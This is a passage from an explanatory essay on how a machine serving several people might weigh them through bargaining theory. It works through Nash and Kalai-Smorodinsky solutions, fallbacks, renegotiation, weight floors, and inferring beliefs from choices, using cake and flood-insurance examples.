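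Suppose Bob turns out to be allergic to the red dye, so the robot can't usefully give him any red cake. The first three policies in the table remain, and Bob's best possible result falls from 30 to 27. With fallbacks of zero, Nash's solution is still (27, 27), because the parties were not going to use the lost options. Kalai and Smorodinsky's solution gives each person the same share of their best possible result, now 92%, so it moves to (27.5, 24.75) and Bob loses 2.25 points because his best possible result fell.

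The difference can also favour the weaker party. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) works through an example in which two people divide a pie. One values a share by its size and the other by the square root of its size, which makes the second person averse to risk. Nash's solution gives this person 33% of the pie, and Kalai and Smorodinsky's gives 38%. The egalitarian solution, which maximises the smaller of the two gains, also gives 38% here. But it compares people's gains directly, so a wrong guess about Emil's β would distort the result.

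### People with little to fall back on

The next table shows what Alice and Bob can expect under both solutions as Alice's fallback improves. Bob's fallback is always zero.

| Alice's fallback | Nash (Alice, Bob) | Kalai and Smorodinsky (Alice, Bob) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27, 27 | 27, 27 |
| 10 | 27, 27 | 27.3, 25.5 |
| 23 | 28, 22.5 | 28.3, 21.1 |
| 25 | 29, 18 | 28.6, 19.8 |
| 28 | 29, 18 | 29.2, 13.8 |
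| 29 | 29.5, 9 | 29.5, 9 |

Bob expects two-thirds less in the last row than in the first because Alice can manage without him, although the cake, his beliefs and his wishes are the same in every row. If a designer used either rule to set the weights in a shared system, a person who could afford their own system would start with more weight than one who couldn't. This doesn't count as a fault under either rule, since both describe what people in these positions might agree to.

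A designer could ignore the real fallbacks and start from what each person is entitled to. If both are entitled to half the cake, worth 20 each, Nash's solution is (27, 27) again. But if Alice could get 28 elsewhere, she would walk away and leave Bob with nothing. The most Bob can get from a deal she would accept is 22.5. He could get more only if somebody stopped Alice from leaving or improved his fallback.

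Being able to wait is another source of bargaining power. Suppose two people take turns proposing how to divide a pie that loses value with every round. If it loses 10% of its value to both of them each round, the first to propose gets 53%. As both become more patient, the advantage of going first disappears and the division approaches Nash's solution. But if the pie loses 1% of its value to Alice and 5% to Bob each round, and Alice proposes first, she gets 84%. Someone who urgently needs the agreement is in Bob's position.

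In Nash's original model, neither party could affect the other's well-being without the other's consent. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extended the theory to cases where the parties can make threats. A party who can credibly threaten to worsen the other's fallback may then get better terms without having more to offer.

### When the cake turns out to be red

Suppose Alice and Bob choose (27, 27) and the cake is red. The robot is about to give all of it to Alice. Bob accepted this risk when he thought it was only 10%, but now he has nothing to gain from the agreement and wants to renegotiate. No new division would be better for both of them, so Alice has no reason to accept one. Bob can change the result only if he has some power over the robot, such as access to its off switch.

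Critch and Russell say that contracts of this kind might help negotiations succeed if the parties are still willing to uphold them after the bets are settled. They expect that principals will usually keep some control over the system, but leave that case to future work.

If each party would reopen the deal after losing, and would succeed in getting half the cake with probability q, both would expect

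27 − 7q

When q is 1, they always share and the bet is worthless. If only Bob has access to the switch and can always force a split, the agreement they signed as worth 27 to each of them is actually worth 18 to Alice and 29 to Bob. Alice should anticipate this and refuse to sign if her fallback is worth more than 18.

One remedy is for each party to leave a deposit with a third party. Reopening the deal gains the loser 20 points, so the deposit would have to be worth more than that to them. People with little money may be unable to leave one, and they may also be the ones with weak fallbacks. Another remedy is a machine that neither party can alter, but then they can't correct it if its designer has misread what they want.

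The problem is worse when a machine runs for a long time, because the loser's prospects can keep shrinking or, as on the frozen lake, collapse after a single move.

The parties could instead plan to renegotiate at regular intervals. *Negotiative Alignment* (2025) favours updating weights over several rounds of negotiation, and notes that disagreement persists when preferences change or new groups become relevant. Renegotiating lets people who were absent at the start take part. But if Alice and Bob renegotiated after seeing the cake, with fallbacks of zero, Nash's solution would be to share it. If they expect this, they can't bet on the colour.

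### What a guarantee costs

The simplest safeguard is to guarantee each person half the cake whatever its colour. Each then gets 20 points instead of the 27 they expect based on their own beliefs, so neither would ask for the guarantee when signing. But if the colour is really a coin toss, each person is 5 points better off on average with the guarantee.

A designer might prefer a milder safeguard, such as a minimum weight for each person. In the cake example, a minimum either changes nothing or makes the robot share every time. After a red cake, Bob's weight is 0.1, and the robot shares the cake only if his weight is at least 1/3. A minimum of 0.3 would triple his weight but still leave him with no cake. Any minimum above 1/3 makes the robot always share, so Alice and Bob each lose the full 7 points.

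Floors work more smoothly when the machine can divide things finely. Take the contract in which Alice and Bob share £100 and each one's utility is the logarithm of their share. The table converts each arrangement into the certain sum that would be worth as much to them:

| Floor on each person's weight | Worst case | Worth to each by their own beliefs | Worth to each if the colour is a coin toss |
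|---|---|---|---|
| None | £10 | £72 | £30 |
| 0.25 | £25 | £67 | £43 |
| 0.5 (always equal) | £50 | £50 | £50 |

A floor of 0.25 costs each of them about £5 by their own estimate and raises the worst case from £10 to £25. Full equality costs £22. A moderate floor may therefore be a good compromise here, particularly for people who suspect they are overconfident.

In a system that makes many decisions, a floor also limits how much more strongly the loser has to feel about a matter to get their way. With a floor of 0.25, Ben wins whenever his stake is more than three times Ana's. Without a floor, his stake would have to be about ten million times hers after a hundred nights with seventy frosts. But if they always care equally about the temperature, Ana wins every time with any floor below 0.5. To protect Ben in that case, the designer would have to guarantee outcomes, for example by letting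 him set the dial on some nights.

### Progress on Critch's list

In 2017, Critch listed problems to solve before anyone could use his result in real negotiations. The first, which he judged the easiest, was that the theorem doesn't account for outside options. *Nash-Bargaining HalpernSGD via Limited-Memory MultiLRSGA* (2026) offers one way to account for them. It lets several objectives compete until they reach an equilibrium, treats each objective's result there as its outside option, and then maximises the product of the objectives' improvements over those results. Nobody has to report the outside options, because the method computes them. But the parties here are training objectives for a machine-learning model, and people's outside options are harder to compute.

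Two other recent approaches get their information about the parties differently. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) tests AI agents that bargain on behalf of a simulated user with landlords, insurers, flatmates and others, and gives each agent the lowest offer it may accept. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) prompts a language model to list everyone involved in a situation and simulate the agreement they would reach, even if some are absent. The result depends on the model's guesses about what these people want and what they could do without a deal.

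The second problem was that a starting weight can't always single out the chosen point. When Alice's fallback is 28, Kalai and Smorodinsky's solution is a mixture of the first two policies. The starting weight that allows it, 18/19, makes the robot indifferent between those policies, so it could choose either one or any mixture of them. Critch suggested altering the utilities slightly to remove such ties. The robot could also draw lots once at the start, with a 23% chance of the first policy and a 77% chance of the second.

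According to *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery* (2026), learned negotiators often propose deals that aren't on the frontier of Pareto-optimal outcomes, and scaling up a poor deal isn't enough to reach Nash's solution. Suppose a negotiator proposes a deal worth 20 to Alice and 10 to Bob, and the designer increases both values in proportion until they reach the frontier. The result is about (29.2, 14.6), far from Nash's (27, 27). The paper instead proposes steering the negotiator towards Nash's solution while it generates a proposal.

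The third problem was trade in information. Suppose Bob knows the baker, and if Alice heard his reasons, she would agree that the cake is 90% likely to be green. By those odds, their bet is worth 3 to her and 27 to him. If he explains and they then share the cake, his expected value drops to 20, so he has a reason to keep quiet. But she could offer him more weight in return for explaining. If her weight fell from 1/2 to 1/3 and the robot gave Bob the whole cake 77.5% of the time and split it otherwise, she would expect 4.5 and he would expect 27.75, which is more than the bet is worth to either of them.

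Selling information is difficult because Alice can't judge its value before she hears it, and once Bob has told her, he has nothing left to sell. MIRI, the institute where Critch worked, summarised the list in *New paper*, which says that it isn't clear how to carry out such trades. The recent work is about related questions. For instance, *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* tests whether agents keep secrets. In 47% of its situations, the user has forbidden the agent to mention a sensitive fact that would be tempting to use.

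Critch also asked for honest reporting. If Alice's real fallback is zero but she claims 28, and Bob believes her, Nash's solution gives her 29 instead of 27 and him 18 instead of 27. If Bob also claims 28, no policy satisfies both claims and they both get nothing. Gibbard's theorems limit what any rule can do about lies, but a fallback is easier to check than a preference, since Alice may be able to produce a rival offer in writing. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026) studies a similar setting, where several agents have private information and different beliefs, and the designer can verify only some of what they report. Its agents are AI systems, so applying it to human principals would take further work.

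Another problem in the social part of Critch's list is learning people's beliefs and utilities. Some recent systems learn utilities during bargaining. In a trading game in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), a programmed agent offers coloured chips to other players. When a player accepts, the agent rules out every valuation under which that player would have refused. This works if people accept whatever benefits them, but a player who turns down good offers to get better ones would mislead the agent. *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (2026) reports that payments between agents can restore social welfare even when the system has to infer what the others want and how they learn. Neither result separates what people want from what they expect to happen.

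### Why somebody buys flood insurance

Hana can insure her house against flooding each year for a premium worth 1 point to her. The insurance is worth her estimate of the chance of a flood times what she would lose in one. If she puts the chance at 20% and would lose 10 points, it is worth 2 points. If she puts it at 2% and would lose 100, it is also worth 2. With β = 1, she buys it in 73% of years in both cases, so the designer could not tell which is true from any number of years of her choices.

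Suppose Hana shares a machine with her neighbour Ivan, who puts the chance of a flood at 5% a year and would lose 50 points. They start with equal weights and treat the years as independent. After ten dry years a flood arrives, and the machine can save only one of the two houses.

| | Hana expects floods (20%, loses 10) | Hana prizes her house (2%, loses 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Value of insurance to her | 2 | 2 |
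| Her weight after ten dry years | 0.15 | 0.58 |
| Her weight once the flood arrives | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Her weight × her loss | 4.2 | 35.3 |
| Ivan's weight × his loss | 29.1 | 32.3 |
| House the machine saves | Ivan's | Hana's |

If the designer wrongly decides that Hana expects floods, the machine underestimates her stake by a factor of ten. The designer has observed only the product of her utility and the probability she assigns to a flood, so overestimating one means underestimating the other. The machine also reduces her weight in every dry year, when her real beliefs should have increased it.

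*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys how economists and computer scientists infer preferences from sequences of choices. A model that attributes the wrong beliefs to people can fit their choices perfectly and still give the wrong rewards. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) gives conditions under which an observer can infer a reward shared by two people who see the world differently. But the observer has to know how each person sees the world, and Hana and Ivan don't share a reward.

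Beliefs are easier to infer when the reward is known. Rawat and Rust give the example of tennis serves, where we can assume the player wants to win the point. The designer could create a similar case for Hana by offering her small bets on whether it will flood. If she takes a bet that pays 10 to 1 but refuses one that pays 3 to 1, she probably puts the chance of a flood somewhere between 9% and 25%, whatever her house is worth to her. But a bet on a flood pays out just when she needs the money, so if her house means a lot to her, she may take the bet as extra insurance, and the designer would again conclude that she expects a flood.
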